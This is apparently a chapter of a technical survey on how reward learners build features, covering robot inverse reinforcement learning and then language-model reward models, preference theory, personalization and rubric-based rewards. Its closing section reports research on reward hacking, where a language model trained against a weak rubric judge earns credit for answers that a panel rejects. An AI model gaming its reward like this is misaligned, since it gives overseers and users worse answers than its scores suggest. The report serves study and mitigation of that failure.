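A learner can also look for features without asking anyone, if it has suitable simpler features to build from. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) started with a large collection of simple component features and built logical combinations of them, such as "driving fast and close to a police car". These combinations serve the same purpose as the product features a designer might add by hand, but the algorithm keeps only those that help explain the demonstrations.

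They tested the method on a simulated highway with two styles of driving. The "lawful" expert avoided speeding in the right lane, and the "outlaw" slowed down near police. The table shows the results for the lawful style. "Boosting" means the learner trains classifiers to tell the expert's path from the path it currently prefers, and adds these classifiers as features.

| Method | Wrong predictions | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
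|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| The same, with boosting | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Boosting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Boosting added features but did not improve on ordinary maximum margin planning, because it could not discard the many irrelevant ones. The researchers then started boosting with a single speed feature that they knew was relevant. This version matched the expert's average speed exactly, but in the videos it sometimes sped in the right lane. Feature construction came much closer to the expert's features, although more than a fifth of its predictions were wrong.

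In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) also built logical combinations of features and reported that these predicted real taxi drivers' behavior with high accuracy. Levine and colleagues' later method uses Gaussian processes to learn a nonlinear reward directly and estimate how relevant each original feature is.

All of these methods can only combine features they already have, so they can't help a car that has no component feature for water.

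### Teaching one feature at a time

Some features are easier to show than to describe. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets a person teach a robot a single new feature by moving the robot. If the robot's existing features explain a person's push poorly, it asks for feature traces, which are short movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach a robot arm about a laptop, the person holds the arm over the laptop and then moves it away, repeating this in several directions. Similarly, a person could teach a car about puddles by driving it out of one a few times.

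A neural network learns the feature, φ, from these traces. It takes the robot's raw state, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In training, it models the probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′ as

exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

This applies the noisy-choice model to a feature instead of a reward. Every earlier state in a trace should have more of the feature than every later one, so each pair of states gives one comparison. Ten traces of 39 states, the average length in the study, give 7,410 comparisons. Another 90 train the network to give all traces similar starting values and similar ending values.

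The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it couldn't explain, and updates the new weight. The reward can remain a weighted sum, even though one of its features is now a neural network.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot arm was given one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature, but lacked another relevant one. The network was also given the two known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than the traces. The researchers measured the error in the learned reward at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many far from the training data.

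The reward built on feature traces had a lower error than the one learned from demonstrations at every amount of data. Its error fell steadily as traces were added, while adding demonstrations did not consistently improve the other reward. With ten traces or ten demonstrations, the reward built on traces also produced movements that scored better under the true reward. One likely reason is that good demonstrations rarely pass through bad states. Someone who always carries the cup around the laptop never shows the cup above it, but a feature trace starts there.

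To see whether non-experts could teach features, the researchers had 12 people give ten traces for each of three features, using a simulator because of the pandemic. The participants' features were far better than random and not significantly worse than those the researchers taught, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Rewards built from the participants' features were also more accurate than those the rival network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, but the researchers provided the corrections that set the weights.

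The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. A person correcting their own robot would first have to work out what bothered them. Bobu and colleagues point out that people might also struggle to give traces for something as abstract as comfort. When the network's input included both positions and orientations, it learned false correlations between them, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of the two.

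*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that start with no features. A person teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the whole task to show how the features trade off.

A network can learn a feature from traces only if its input includes the information the feature depends on. Ngui and colleagues tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. The original network had no information about the cup, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Two networks that received a graph of the objects and their attributes learned almost perfectly that the robot needn't avoid the laptop when the cup is closed. To teach this, the researchers added traces that showed indifference by keeping the feature constant. They made all the traces themselves, so we don't know whether other people would think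 to show the robot what they don't care about.

### Replacing the list with a neural network

The rival in Bobu and colleagues' experiments came from a separate line of work that gives up the feature list altogether. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Ziebart and colleagues' probability model but replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. To make the teacher's paths more likely, the learner changes the network's parameters in the direction

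(average of ∇R over the teacher's paths) − (average of ∇R over the model's paths),

where ∇R shows how the reward of a path responds to a small change in each parameter. If the reward is linear, ∇R is just the list of features, φ(path), and the expression is the familiar feature difference. In a neural network, ∇R itself changes during training, so the learner is in effect revising its features as it goes.

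The average over the model's paths is hard to compute for a robot arm, which can move in infinitely many ways. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) estimated it by sampling paths from a policy that they improved along with the reward. They corrected for the paths that this policy produced too often.

Bayesian REX, a method by Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), uses a linear reward in its last step. It first trains a network to turn video game images into a short list of features, then freezes the network and learns only the weights on those features from preferences between demonstrations. Each demonstration's features are then fixed, so testing new weights takes little more than a multiplication. The method could generate 100,000 plausible sets of weights in five minutes on a laptop. These sets show how uncertain the reward is, and generating them would take far longer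 if the network had to be retrained for each one. But the frozen features can still omit something the teacher cares about.

A reward function can have more parameters without having a more complicated formula. The 360 million parameters in Barnes and colleagues' route model for Google Maps include separate rewards for individual road segments, which amounts to Abbeel and Ng's table of features on a global scale. These rewards can make up for missing information about a road without identifying what is missing. In Nottingham, for example, the model corrected for an error in the map data, which listed a usable road as private. But such a table doesn't generalize, so the approach needs enough trips on each road. The owner of a single household robot wouldn't have that much data, as Google does.

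### Language models that suggest features

Someone who hears that a robot carried coffee over a laptop can guess the missing feature without a single demonstration. Language models can often make the same guess. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, used this to extend a linear reward automatically:

1. The robot computes the best path under its current features and weights.
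2. A language model compares this path with the teacher's demonstration and names one feature that would explain the difference.
3. The language model writes code to calculate the feature.
4. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits new weights to the longer list.

The robot repeats these steps until its path is close enough to the demonstration. Peng and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm carrying a mug, among other tasks. The table shows results in new scenes where the relevant object had moved. A score of 1 means the best possible path by the true reward, and 0 means the worst. Random paths scored between 0.34 and 0.38.

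| What the person wanted | Reward learned from raw state | Language model lists all features at once | Language model writes the whole reward | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Stay close to the table | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Keep the mug upright | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Keep away from the person | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

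Learning from the raw state was hardly better than choosing at random. The language model on its own did better but tended to list many irrelevant features. Adding features one at a time helped most with the laptop, but when the robot had to avoid the person, this method worked only as well as letting the language model write the whole reward. The experiment also gave the method an advantage by using the true features to decide when to stop, whereas a real robot would have to ask someone whether it had done well enough.

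If a robot only adds features, its list will fill up with features that are too specific or no longer relevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* therefore uses a language model to add, generalize, and remove features. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, generalize it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In seven simulated navigation tasks that needed different combinations of these edits, the method scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the same scale. Peng and colleagues' method scored 1.00 when the robot only had to add a feature but 0.59 when it had to generalize one.

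Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm over five rounds, as the objects around it changed. They rated the three-operation method significantly higher on understanding their intent than both Peng and colleagues' method and a method that starts with a long list of features and only removes them. They did not find it significantly easier to use. The researchers had assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and most people would share each of them.

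A language model guesses at features from common sense. It may well suggest water as a missing feature to the owner of a skidding car, but it is unlikely to guess that someone wants the car to stay off one particular rug for sentimental reasons. Both studies list this as a limitation. Both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but better common sense still wouldn't reveal a preference that the owner has never expressed.

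Language can also help a neural reward ignore irrelevant inputs. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads an instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant to the instruction. Training then penalizes the network if its reward changes when the other numbers do. A network that received the same instructions without these marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

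With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions, such as "stay away", nearly half were irrelevant. Comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path often revealed what they wanted the robot to avoid, and reduced the irrelevant share to about 30 percent. Because the marks can be wrong, Hwang and colleagues penalize the network for using unmarked numbers instead of deleting those numbers. When they did delete them, the network did poorly with the language model's marks, though not with perfect ones.

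### What learned features cost

A network that learns its own features usually needs more data than a weighted sum of a few known ones. Some methods reduce this need by asking people for other input, such as traces or a spoken reason. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) instead saves data by using a hand-written weighted sum, or a reward written by a language model, as prior knowledge when learning from preferences.

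Learned features can also be hard to interpret. A designer can see what a weight of −5 on wetness means and change it if it is wrong, but to interpret a weight on a neural network's output, they must also understand what the network computes. Bobu and colleagues checked their features by plotting them across the arm's reach, which works for a distance but would be harder for a feature that depends on many variables. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) avoids neural rewards for this reason and automatically selects features from the robot's state. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a program that explains the demonstrations, so that a designer can inspect and test it. The program can be nonlinear, so it may be easy to read and still fall outside the theory of linear rewards.

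That theory assumes a fixed list of features. If the learner freezes its features before it learns the weights, as Bayesian REX does, the earlier guarantees apply, but only to the part of the teacher's reward that those features can express. If the features keep changing, a correct weight may become wrong in the next round because it then multiplies a different feature.

An imperfect feature can be much better than none. Suppose the car learns a wetness feature that is never off by more than 0.1. If the true weight is −5, the reward is off by at most 0.5 per step. By Abbeel and Ng's bound with γ = 0.9, this error adds at most 2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 10 to the gap between teacher and learner, compared with 50 if the car has no wetness feature.

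Experiments usually measure average errors, but the bound depends on the largest one. A feature that is perfect in 99 percent of states and completely wrong in the rest would have a mean squared error of only 0.01. If the car classifies those few states as dry when they are wet, a planner that searches for high reward may send the car to them.

If the feature list includes wetness from the start and wetness is measured correctly, Gupta and colleagues' method limits the car's total loss to about 113 on the teacher's scale. Without the wetness feature, a car that loses 1.0 per corridor exceeds that limit after 114 corridors. But if the designer also adds 50 irrelevant features to be safe, the limit rises to about 2,000.

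## Do language-model reward models use the same linear form?

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. Its last step is usually a weighted sum of features, as in the robot examples, but the network learns the features along with the weights.

To build a reward model, developers usually start with a trained language model and remove its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The rest of the network turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, h, called the hidden representation. A new last layer then computes the reward,

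r = ŵᵀh + b,

where b is a constant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as the typical design, and *CRISP* (2026) uses it to judge whether answers are culturally appropriate.

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives the probability of that choice as

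P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ŵᵀ(h₁ − h₂))).

This is the noisy-choice model with two options. Only the feature difference matters, and b cancels.

### One comparison

Suppose h has two numbers. The first answer has features (0.9, 0.2), the second answer has features (0.4, 0.6), and the weights are (2, 1). The feature difference is (0.5, −0.4), so the first answer scores 0.6 higher and the model gives it a 65 percent chance of being preferred.

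If the person prefers the second answer, training moves the weights in the direction

(1 − P(observed choice)) × (h of the preferred answer − h of the other).

With a step size of 1, the update is 0.65 × (−0.5, 0.4), and the weights become (1.68, 1.26). The probability of the person's choice rises from 35 to 42 percent. The preference perceptron would add the same feature difference without the factor of 0.65, which is one minus the choice's probability under the model before the update.

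### How this differs from the robot case

A robot's designer usually chooses the features and then keeps them fixed. In a reward model, the same comparison that changes the weights normally also changes the network that produces h. *CRISP* trains the whole network this way, so every training step can change the features of all answers, including those people have already compared. One exception is *OR Else* (2026), which freezes the network and trains only a small nonlinear final part.

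The learned features also have no names. The frozen network in *OR Else* is small by current standards, but its h has 2,048 numbers, and none of them needs to correspond to anything a person would recognize. Different sets of features can give the same rewards. In the example, twice the first feature plus the second equals 1.5 times their sum plus 0.5 times their difference. A network that computed the sum and the difference instead would therefore give identical scores with weights (1.5, 0.5).

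The linear last layer restricts the reward very little because the network can adapt its features, and could even compute the entire reward as a single feature. The limits on what preferences a weighted sum can express therefore matter less here than for a short list of hand-picked features. But a single score per answer still can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or two people who disagree.

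The last layer can also affect how a reward model handles new wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the linear design with an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much its probability has risen since training began. They trained both on the same data, starting from the same six language models. The linear design was more robust to paraphrased or translated answers, while the implicit one did as well or better on math and code. With a linear last layer, raising one answer's score tends to raise the scores of answers with similar h. In an implicit model, raising an answer's score can leave the score of a reworded version unchanged or even lower it.

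### What the theory assumes

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the features φ are known and fixed and that training changes only the last layer, because it is hard to prove much about weights whose features keep changing. They acknowledge in a footnote that the features can also change in InstructGPT, the OpenAI system they use as their example.

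Under this assumption, with n comparisons and d features, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(average of [(ŵ − w∗)ᵀ(φ(answer 1) − φ(answer 2))]²) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The left side is the typical error in the estimated reward difference between two answers, averaged over the pairs in the data. C depends on how large the features and weights can be. With four times as many comparisons, the limit on this error is half as large.

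But this limits the error only for feature differences that the data cover. Suppose the answers in a typical pair differ by 0.5 in accuracy and by 0.05 in length, and the two differences are uncorrelated. If the typical error is 0.1, the weight on accuracy can be off by at most 0.2, but the weight on length can be off by 2. This hardly matters for the pairs in the data, but if a language model then learns to write answers that are longer by 1, their estimated reward could be wrong by 2.

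Zhu, Jordan and Jiao measure the consequences by the latent loss, averaged over prompts. They construct a case with four possible answers in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the data contain. This can happen when a poor answer appears in only one comparison and wins by chance, because its estimated reward can then be as high as the model allows.

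Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate, which lowers an answer's score when the data cover its features poorly. In the same four-answer case, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The penalty works best on features measured relative to a reference answer. For example, if the only two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first weight. A naive penalty for this uncertainty could be arbitrarily large, even though the first feature is the same in both answers and can't affect the choice. Subtracting (1, 0) from both makes the first feature zero, so uncertainty about its weight no longer adds to the penalty.

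The result gives a reason to penalize a language model if training it to earn a high reward moves it too far from the original model. Developers often use this penalty, which keeps the model's answers close to those the data cover.

Even good coverage doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the right features. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a preference label doesn't show which quality decided the choice. If most preferred answers are detailed and polite, the model may reward detail and politeness everywhere, including in math problems where the person cares about correctness.

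### Shared features, personal weights

If half the users like long answers and half like short ones, a single weight on length will be close to zero, which suits neither group. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives each person their own weights on a shared set of features.

Their method first learns the features from many people's comparisons, using a record of who made each one. It then freezes the features and fits a new person's weights to a few of that person's own comparisons. This second step meets the theory's requirement that the features be fixed.

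They tested this on simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The reward model had to learn its own features without seeing this list. With 32 features and ten comparisons from each of 500 users who were not in the training data, it predicted about 70 percent of those users' choices.

Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did no better than leaving it unchanged. This suggests that a network trained on pooled preferences may not learn the features on which people differ. Two language models from 2024 did no better than chance when given the ten comparisons as examples in the prompt, though current models might do better.

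Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models in place of users. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but neither test involved individual people.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same linear model in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* and tested it with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between a default GPT-4o answer and one adapted to those weights, without knowing which was which. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77 percent).

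The features came from simulated users with simple traits, such as a preference for concise answers, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people. But the adapted answers were compared only with default answers, so part of the gain could have come from changes that nearly everyone would like. Adapting some answers to another volunteer's weights would have tested this.

Shenfeld and colleagues also choose which questions to ask. They pick pairs of answers whose feature difference is poorly covered by the person's earlier choices, where the error bound is weakest. Fifteen such questions were as useful as more than 40 random ones. The weights are still uncertain after so few questions, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for treating them as exact.

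### Giving the features names

A designer who wants to know what a set of preferences rewards can't learn much from 2,048 unnamed numbers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract a short list of readable features instead:

1. They convert each answer to a list of numbers with a standard text-embedding model and subtract one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data into a few simple components, describes each difference using about four of 32 features.
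3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. The researchers keep a description only if it predicts the feature in other pairs.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, after accounting for length.

The method therefore starts from a feature difference and ends with a weight for each named feature. The table shows some results from widely used preference datasets.

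| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |

The readable features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1. These few named features thus achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

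The weights describe which answers people chose, but not always their reasons. The annotators behind the sustainability result were mostly center or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked answers that brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant. A reward model that learned only the negative weight could also penalize answers that mention sustainability where it is relevant. A robot makes the same kind of error when its features omit water and it learns a false weight on deviation.

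Naming the features makes some errors in the data easier to fix. In LMArena, where visitors vote between two answers, many of the refusals they voted against were correct refusals of harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Training a reward model on the corrected data raised its score on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (chance was 25 percent) without lowering its overall performance.

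The method can also show what can't be learned from a dataset. If the two answers in every pair express the same values, the labels can't show which values people prefer. Developers can check for this before paying for labels.

### Learning from edits

People who use a language model to draft emails often correct the drafts anyway, which gives the model feedback without extra work. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treated these edits as coactive feedback and extended Shivaswamy and Joachims' regret bound to nonlinear rewards:

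average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) × (Σ ξₜ + total loss of the preference learner).

With a linear reward and the perceptron, this gives the original bound. Tucker and colleagues don't expect such an explicit bound for large neural networks, so for those networks the theorem identifies which quantity has to be small but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

They tested the approach on three standard tasks with language models of 124 million to 13 billion parameters. In all three, learning from improved drafts was faster than learning from comparisons between two of the model's own drafts. Their algorithm keeps coactive learning's form of feedback but uses an implicit reward instead of a weighted sum. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyzes several other ways to learn from edits.

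### Rubrics bring back hand-designed features

Some developers have returned to explicit features by scoring answers with a rubric, a list of written criteria for a particular prompt. A language model acts as judge and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If gₖ is 1 when the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and all the weights are positive, the reward is

Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ.

This is a linear reward with named features and known weights. The uncertainty is now about whether the rubric matches what people want and whether the judge applies it correctly.

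*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for recommending emergency care and 2 points for each of four easier criteria, such as listing possible causes. An answer that meets only the easy criteria scores 8/13, or 0.62. An answer that recommends emergency care and meets one easy criterion scores 7/13, or 0.54. Training on this reward would favor the first answer. An alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them, which is equivalent to using the product of their marks as a feature.

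Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied both a judge's errors and gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the results.

With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and leveled off. Of the credit the model had just started to earn on the medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. The most common error was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A judge's errors are errors in measuring a feature, and training favors answers where those errors raise the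 reward.

Better judging didn't solve the problem of missing criteria. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. They rated five qualities on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
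|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

A likely reason is that the rubrics put 90.2 percent of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6 percent on checking facts or avoiding faults. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of how optimizing a partial list can sacrifice whatever the list omits. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the balance of criteria would prevent the decline. All the judges were language models, and each setup had only one training run.

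Several newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to cater to a judge's quirks but can't add missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, much as coactive critiquing adds a feature when the existing ones can't explain a correction. It also tries to preserve the original rubric's intended requirements, so a quality that nobody considered when writing the rubric could still go unrewarded.
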